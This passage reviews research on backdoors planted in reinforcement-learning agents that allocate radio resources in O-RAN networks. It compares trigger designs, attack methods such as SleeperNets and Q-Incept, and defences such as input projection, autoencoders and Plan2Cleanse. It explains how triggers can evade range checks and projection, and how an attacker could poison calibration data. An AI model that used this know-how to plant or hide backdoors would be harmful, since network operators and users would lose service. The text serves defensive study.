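Lacava and colleagues chose the in-range trigger to avoid anomaly detectors and expected the negative trigger to be easy to detect. Both worked equally well, and the researchers conclude that an attacker gains little from knowing how mobile networks behave. That is true of the attack success rate, but such knowledge should still help an attacker avoid detection.

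The in-range trigger is also less natural than it sounds, because its values never occur in the dataset. The number of phones runs from 1 to 20 but is never 19, and the power headroom is always 0 or 31, never 15. Both triggers therefore meet the condition in the SleeperNets proof, and the results don't show how well the attack works with values that the agent also sees in honest data.

| Check | In-range trigger | Negative trigger |
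|---|---|---|
| Is each value physically possible? | Passes | Fails |
| Does each value lie between the recorded minimum and maximum? | Passes | Fails |
| Does each value occur in the recorded data? | Fails | Fails |

The first two checks take a few lines of code and would stop the negative trigger every time. After detecting negative values, it would be safer for the xApp to reject the report and keep the previous allocation than to replace the values with zeros. With zeros, the agent would receive the readings of an idle phone and might therefore reduce the slice's PRBs, which is what the attacker wanted.

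The third check is less practical. Phones in a commercial network report many different headroom values, and an operator that rejected every value absent from a 73-hour recording would discard a lot of legitimate data.

Comparing KPIs with each other would work better. In the live test described below, only one phone was connected, while the trigger reported 19. An xApp could compare the reported number of phones with the number that have their own readings. To pass this check, an attacker would have to invent readings for another 18 phones or wait until 19 were really connected.

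The agent may not need the whole trigger. The in-range trigger probably stands out because of its headroom of 15, since its count of 19 lies between 18 and 20, which are both in the data. In the negative trigger, −1 byte is almost the same as 0 on a scale that runs to 184,665 bytes, whereas −2 Mbit/s is below zero by 14% of the throughput range. The researchers do not report tests with each value on its own. If a headroom of 15 were enough by itself, ordinary phones would set off the backdoor by accident, and the operator might notice the slice slowing down for no apparent reason.

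Someone with a modified phone might also be able to set off the backdoor on purpose, because phones report their own headroom. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) focus on triggers that occur in an agent's normal data and consider them a greater threat than unusual ones. A range check could not stop such a trigger, and a stricter check would also reject genuine readings.

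Lacava and colleagues describe an attacker who alters KPIs on the E2 link, writes false ones to the shared database, or changes them after an xApp has read them from it. They do not test a phone as the source of the trigger.

### The test on a running network

Lacava and colleagues then installed a poisoned agent as an xApp on Colosseum, where it controlled a base station with 50 PRBs. They had poisoned the agent using SleeperNets with a budget of 10%, a constant of 0.1 and the in-range trigger. One phone in the broadband slice downloaded data throughout the test, and the other two slices had no users.

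For the first 21 seconds, the xApp behaved normally and gave the broadband slice about 30 PRBs. Once the attack began, the allocation fell to 3 PRBs and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about 9% of the altered inputs failed to activate the backdoor. The attacker had to keep altering the reports, since the xApp based each decision on new input.

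The loss is close to what we would expect from the ASR. If the slice gets 3 PRBs 91% of the time and 30 PRBs the rest, it averages 5.4 PRBs, 82% less than before. The download used TCP, which slows down when the network is congested and speeds up again only gradually. It probably could not make full use of the short periods with 30 PRBs, which would explain why the loss was slightly more than 82%.

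The amount of data waiting at the base station, a KPI that an operator might monitor, fell by about 50% during the attack because TCP had slowed the sender down. An alarm for growing queues would therefore have missed the problem. The queue would have grown if the traffic had arrived at a constant rate, like the broadband traffic in the training data.

The paper describes the result as an 87% loss of network performance, but the test used only one phone on one base station. In a busy cell, other slices could use the PRBs taken from the broadband slice, so the total loss would be smaller. Broadband users would bear most of it because they would have to share the remaining 3 PRBs. The test shows that a backdoor planted with recorded data still worked in a running control loop, which tests on stored data alone could not show.

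### What the attacker had to control

The attacker in these experiments trained the model, as a dishonest vendor in an application marketplace could. Lacava and colleagues left out a weaker attacker who can alter the KPIs but has no access to the model. They consider that attacker unlikely in O-RAN because the specifications require developers to train a model offline before installing it.

An attacker who could only poison a public dataset would have a harder task than the one in the tests. SleeperNets rewrites rewards after each episode, using what the agent earned in that episode, whereas a dataset is finished before training begins. The attacker could change some rewards by falsifying the requested and granted PRBs in the dataset, from which the reward is calculated, but could not adjust those rewards to the agent's progress. The results therefore do not show that a poisoned dataset alone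 would plant this backdoor.

A vendor that writes the whole xApp could also starve a slice with a few lines of ordinary code, but someone who inspected the code could find those lines. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas, Caron and colleagues, criticises earlier research on backdoored agents for assuming that the attacker has full access to training, and studies backdoors that an attacker adds afterwards.

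If the operator trains its own agent and an intruder tampers with the training, checking the rewards could reveal the attack. PRB counts are never negative, so an unaltered reward in this system can't be negative either. TrojDRL's reward of −0.5 would fail this check, and so would the rewards left after the large deductions that SleeperNets makes when $\alpha$ is 1. In the invented example above, the rewritten rewards are −19.5 and −22.5.

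*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) confirms that earlier attacks fail once the training system enforces realistic limits on rewards, and presents a new attack designed to work within them. Such limits do not help when the vendor is the attacker, because the vendor runs the training.

Lacava and colleagues suggest adversarial training and anomaly detection as defences but did not test any defence. Kiourti and colleagues had already tried Neural Cleanse on an agent playing Breakout. It produced a pattern close enough to the real trigger, a small patch in the corner of the screen, for a person to recognise it. It failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random, because there was no single target action to search for.

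The slicing agent has a single target action, and the in-range trigger changes only two inputs. If the vendor supplied the model's parameters, Neural Cleanse might therefore find an unusually small mask for the 3-PRB allocation.

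## Removing backdoor triggers from the data an xApp receives

An operator that buys an xApp may receive a closed program whose model it cannot inspect or retrain. Uddin and colleagues designed ORAN-DEFEND for this situation. They reject Neural Cleanse because they say it needs white-box access or training data, and the vendor of a closed xApp supplies neither. An operator could record clean samples to replace the training data, but it would still lack access to the model. Kiourti and colleagues had also concluded that defences designed for classifiers do not extend to DRL agents.

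ORAN-DEFEND cleans the model's input without changing the model. It sits between the RIC and the xApp, so it could remove a trigger that arrived over the E2 link or through the shared database. It could not stop code inside the xApp from adding the trigger after reading the data.

### Keeping only the normal directions of variation

KPIs tend to move together. When a phone's signal improves, for example, its throughput usually rises and its error rate falls. Clean inputs therefore vary mainly in a few directions, and a trigger that changes KPIs in an unusual combination may lie outside them. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to protect agents that play video games. ORAN-DEFEND applies their method to KPIs:

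1. The operator runs the xApp where no attacker can reach it, such as in a test cell, and records its inputs.
2. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation, finds the directions in which these inputs vary most around their average.
3. The operator keeps the most important directions and discards the rest.
4. While the network runs, the defence replaces each new input with the nearest point that the kept directions can reach, and passes that point to the xApp.

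The last step is a projection. If $\mu$ is the average clean input and the columns of $U$ are the kept directions, the xApp receives

$$\hat{s} = \mu + U U^{\top}(s - \mu)$$

instead of the input $s$.

Suppose an xApp reads only two KPIs, signal quality and throughput, on scales where 0 is the average. In clean data they rise and fall together, so the readings lie along the direction (1, 1). Projection then replaces both values with their mean. The true reading in this example is (1, 1), and an attacker adds one of three triggers:

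| Trigger | Reading with trigger | Reading after projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Projection completely removes the trigger along (1, −1) but leaves the one along (1, 1) unchanged. It removes only part of the trigger that changes signal quality alone. It also alters clean data. For example, a genuine reading of (1.2, 0.8) becomes (1, 1).

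The distance between the original and projected readings can also be used to raise an alarm. It is 1.41 for the first trigger and 0 for the second, which passes through the projection unchanged and so raises no alarm. ORAN-DEFEND sets the alarm threshold so that 99% of the clean recordings fall below it. If the xApp received four inputs per second and conditions matched the recordings, that threshold would cause about 144 false alarms an hour.

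For 160 input values and 20 directions, the projection needs about 6,400 multiplications per decision, which a modern processor can do in far less than a millisecond.

### What the mathematical guarantee requires

Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose when an attacker uses the trigger and the defence is active:

$$V^* - V \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d} \lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

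$V^*$ is the best possible long-term reward and $V$ is the reward with the defence. $L$ limits how quickly the agent's action probabilities can change with its input, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $d$ is the number of directions kept. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean data along one direction, so the sum measures how much normal variation the projection discards. The term $\varepsilon$ covers errors in estimating the directions and shrinks as the operator records more clean data.

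The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. The trigger in one of Bharti and colleagues' experiments meets this assumption because it uses a byte of the game's memory that is always zero in normal play.

ORAN-DEFEND adopts the formula, but the formula guarantees very little in its setting. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front of the square root is 10,000 times $L$, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect no more than 100. The study discards the least variation, 0.69, when it keeps 80 directions. If this is the sum in the formula, $L$ would have to be below about 0.012 for the limit to fall under 100. An agent that changed its behaviour so slowly would hardly respond to its input. The study's agent also always chooses the action with the higher score, so when the scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in input can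 switch its decision.

### A test in which the trigger fits the defence

Uddin and colleagues tested ORAN-DEFEND on recordings from Colosseum. Each input contained eight KPIs over 20 time steps, or 160 values. The KPIs were bit rate, block error rate and modulation and coding scheme (each for uploads and downloads), signal strength, and signal-to-noise ratio. The operator's clean sample had 2,048 inputs, and the defence kept 20 directions.

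The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each action and takes the best. It had two actions, a nominal one that maintains service and a harmful one that degrades it. The researchers planted backdoors with four attacks. Two were versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and the others were new to O-RAN:

- BadRL poisons only the training steps at which the attacker's action would cost the agent most, so that it can plant the backdoor with fewer changes.
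- Q-Incept, which Rathbun and colleagues designed to stay within realistic limits on rewards, adds invented experiences to the memory from which the agent learns. In these experiences, the trigger is present, the agent takes the harmful action, and the reward is good.

This version of SleeperNets mixes two fixed reward changes and, unlike the original, does not cancel the agent's later rewards. That cancellation was the original's main advantage over TrojDRL, so the results give little evidence of how well the defence would work against the attack in MalO-RAN.

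All four attacks start from the same kind of tampering, which lowers bit rates and coding schemes and raises error rates. In the main test, however, the researchers removed the part of this change that lay in the clean directions, then used the remainder to train and trigger the backdoors. In the two-KPI example, a change of (−1.5, −0.5) would become (−0.5, 0.5), which projection removes completely.

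When the trigger was confined to the directions the operator discards, the defence recovered 100% of the reward lost to each attack and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful decisions. The alarm separated clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly. But the experiment imposed this restriction, which the defence needs to work, and a real attacker would have no reason to follow it.

The "100% recovery" result also shows only that the agent stopped choosing the harmful action, not that users' throughput recovered. The agent's reward is the recorded change in service quality minus a penalty for each harmful action. Over a 50-step episode, a penalty of 0.12 per step adds up to 4.74 after discounting. The attacked agent's total reward was −4.91, but only −0.16 without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the measured damage.

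In clean data, the nominal action is always the right one, so a defence that replaced every input with the average reading would probably score 100% too. Two other results support this. Recovery remained at 100% with only eight clean samples, although eight individual inputs cannot define 20 directions. (The study calls the samples "states" in one place and "episodes" in another.) It also remained at 100% when tampered calibration data rotated the kept directions by an average of about 79 degrees. The agent must have lost much of the normal variation in its input, but it still made the right choice. A slicing agent with 21 allocations needs that variation, so the same defence could make its ordinary decisions worse.

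### Ordinary tampering with KPIs

Uddin and colleagues also tested triggers that still contained the clean part. The table shows how much of the lost reward each defence recovered. The second column gives the length of the discarded part divided by the length of the whole trigger.

| Attack | Part of trigger outside clean directions | Projection | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, then projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
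| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Projection almost completely failed against two attacks and recovered less than a quarter of the loss from a third. This is less surprising given how much of each trigger remains after projection. A trigger with 67.4% of its length outside the clean directions keeps 74% of its length, because the parts inside and outside are at right angles. TrojDRL's trigger keeps 93%, and even BadRL's keeps about 17%, though that was too little to activate the backdoor. BadRL was also the weakest attack in this test, reducing the total reward to −2.2, compared with about −4.7 for the others.

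The figure for SleeperNets is uncertain. The paper gives 22.1% in the table that compares projection with an autoencoder, and 7.5% in another table for what appears to be the same test. It does not explain the difference, but projection performs poorly on either figure.

Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share of the trigger outside the clean directions is the only predictor of recovery. Recovery rises with that share across the four results, but each result comes from a different attack with a differently trained agent. Testing one agent with triggers at several angles would separate the effect of direction from that of training.

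The alarm also failed, doing little better than chance against the three attacks that projection could not stop. For TrojDRL, tampered inputs tended to look more normal than untampered ones. A separate neural network distinguished tampered inputs perfectly using ratios between KPIs and checks of physical consistency. However, it was trained on examples of the tampering, which an operator would not have for an unknown trigger.

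### Why the autoencoder did better

Bharti and colleagues point out that SVD is a special case of an autoencoder. SVD projection can represent only linear relationships between KPIs, whereas a neural autoencoder can also represent curved ones. Throughput, for instance, rises with signal quality and then levels off once the phone reaches its highest coding scheme. An attacker can choose a pair of values in the same plane as the clean data but off the curve. Projection leaves this pair unchanged, while an autoencoder trained on clean data tends to move it back towards the curve.

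The autoencoder compressed each 160-value input to 24 values and was trained only on clean inputs. Its average squared error on clean data was 0.124, on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. It therefore lost roughly 12% of the normal variation, and because the test had only one correct action, it cannot show whether losing that variation matters. The study also did not test triggers designed to survive the autoencoder.

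A trigger made of ordinary readings, like those Ashcraft and colleagues studied, would defeat both methods. The in-range trigger in MalO-RAN is a less extreme case, with a power headroom of 15, about halfway between the only two recorded values, 0 and 31. SVD could well keep a direction along which headroom varies, in which case this intermediate value would pass through the projection. An autoencoder might move the headroom towards 0 or 31, but nobody has tested either defence on this trigger.

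### When the clean recordings are not clean

SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, whether a phone or an attacker caused it. In the earlier example with two KPIs, clean data might have a variance of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). If an attacker adds (3, −3) to 10% of the recordings, the variance along (1, −1) rises to about 1.7, nearly as much as along (1, 1). An operator who keeps every direction with substantial variation would then also keep the trigger's direction.

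In the experiment, when 10% of the calibration data contained ordinary tampering, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%, while recovery from Q-Incept rose from 0% to 33%. The study does not explain this increase.

The operator therefore needs recordings from a place the attacker cannot reach, and they must also cover the conditions in the live network. A test cell with a few stationary phones would not produce the same KPIs as a full train or a crowded stadium. The projection could then remove the patterns these genuine conditions cause, as it would a trigger, just when the xApp has to respond to them.

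### Why TrojDRL worked here but not in MalO-RAN

TrojDRL's attack success rate was 100% against Uddin and colleagues' agent and below 1% against the slicing agent of Lacava and colleagues. Both teams trained on Colosseum recordings, but almost everything else differed:

| | MalO-RAN | ORAN-DEFEND |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 21 | 2 |
| Success rate of random choice | 4.8% | 50% |
| Learning method | Proximal policy optimisation | Deep Q-network |
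| Trigger | Two or three KPIs set to fixed values | Bit rates, error rates and coding schemes altered over 20 time steps |
| Poisoned training data | 0.5% to 25% of inputs | Every step in about half of the episodes |
| Attacker can override actions in training | Yes | No |

The trigger in ORAN-DEFEND is much easier to recognise because it changes many values at once, and the agent encountered it far more often. The attacker's control over training does not explain the result, since the attacker with less control succeeded.

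The rewards probably also matter. In ORAN-DEFEND, the attacker adds a bonus for the harmful action and subtracts the same amount for the nominal one. The agent's choice appears to have little effect on the recorded service quality, so even a small bonus gives the harmful action the higher reward. The slicing agent, by contrast, loses a large reward when it starves the broadband slice.

The studies changed all these conditions together, so their results cannot show which one made the difference. Repeating the slicing experiment with only two allocations, and then with a larger share of poisoned data, would begin to separate the effects.

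### Searching for a trigger in a simulator

A trigger can also be a sequence of individually normal events. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against such triggers that also treats the agent as a closed program. The defence needs a simulator of the network but no clean recordings.

In the mobile-network test, the agent decides which cell serves each phone and how much power to allocate. The attacker controls one phone and activates the backdoor with a sequence of signal measurements, which requires no access to E2 or the shared database.

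Before installing the agent, the operator searches for sequences that make it perform badly. The search scores a sequence of phone behaviour $a_1, \dots, a_T$ by the reward the agent loses:

$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, so a high score means poor performance. Trying every sequence would take too long, so the defence uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds sequences step by step and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step, it tries either a random measurement or one close to the most damaging measurement found so far. It then replays the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure. In this test, a sequence counted as a trigger if it disrupted another phone's connection even though that phone's signal had been stable.

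The second part of the defence runs while the network is operating. If a phone's behaviour is close to a known trigger, the defence simulates the agent's chosen action and several slight variations of it, then uses the one with the best result. Otherwise, it uses the agent's chosen action.

Chen and colleagues ran their tests in mobile-env, a general platform for training agents to manage phones and base stations. They call it an O-RAN simulator, but the experiments they describe include no RIC or E2 link. They trained ten backdoored agents and grouped them by how readily the trigger activated the backdoor. The table shows the share of 500 searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier defence, trains a second agent to look for triggers.

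| How readily the backdoor activates | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse was much better at finding the stealthier backdoors and found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. It missed the rarely activated backdoors in about a quarter of searches. Repeating the search should help, although some agents may be consistently harder to test.

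With the defence running, the average data rate under attack stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second, even for the two stealthier groups. This is at most 5% below the 12.1 gigabytes per second of an agent without a backdoor. These rates are implausible for a mobile network, since 12.1 gigabytes per second is about 97 gigabits per second. The study shows the rate without a defence only in a plot.

Each correction took 26.1 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for all but the shortest near-real-time control loops. The paper's main text describes 50 one-step simulations, while the appendix lists 10 five-step simulations. Both need 50 simulated steps, so the computing time may be similar, but a one-step simulation cannot show harm that appears later.

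Chen and colleagues also compared Plan2Cleanse with projection and Neural Cleanse on Atari games, where the trigger was a small patch on the screen. These are the average scores in Breakout:

| Defence | Score with trigger | Score without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Projection | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 20.5 | 22.9 |

Neural Cleanse damaged the agent more than the trigger did. Projection worked best against the trigger but lowered the score by about 6% when there was no attack. The game requires different actions at different moments, so it can show this kind of performance loss, which the two-action O-RAN test could not. Plan2Cleanse avoided the loss because it intervened only when a trigger was present.

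The simulator is the main obstacle to using Plan2Cleanse in a real network. Within a few milliseconds, it has to start from the network's current state and predict how each possible action would affect every phone. Chen and colleagues argue that moderate errors are acceptable because the defence only compares short simulations. They tested the defence with noisy rewards in a robot-control task, but not with a simulator that predicts the network's behaviour incorrectly. A detailed model of a busy cell would probably also run more slowly than mobile-env, leaving less time to compare actions.
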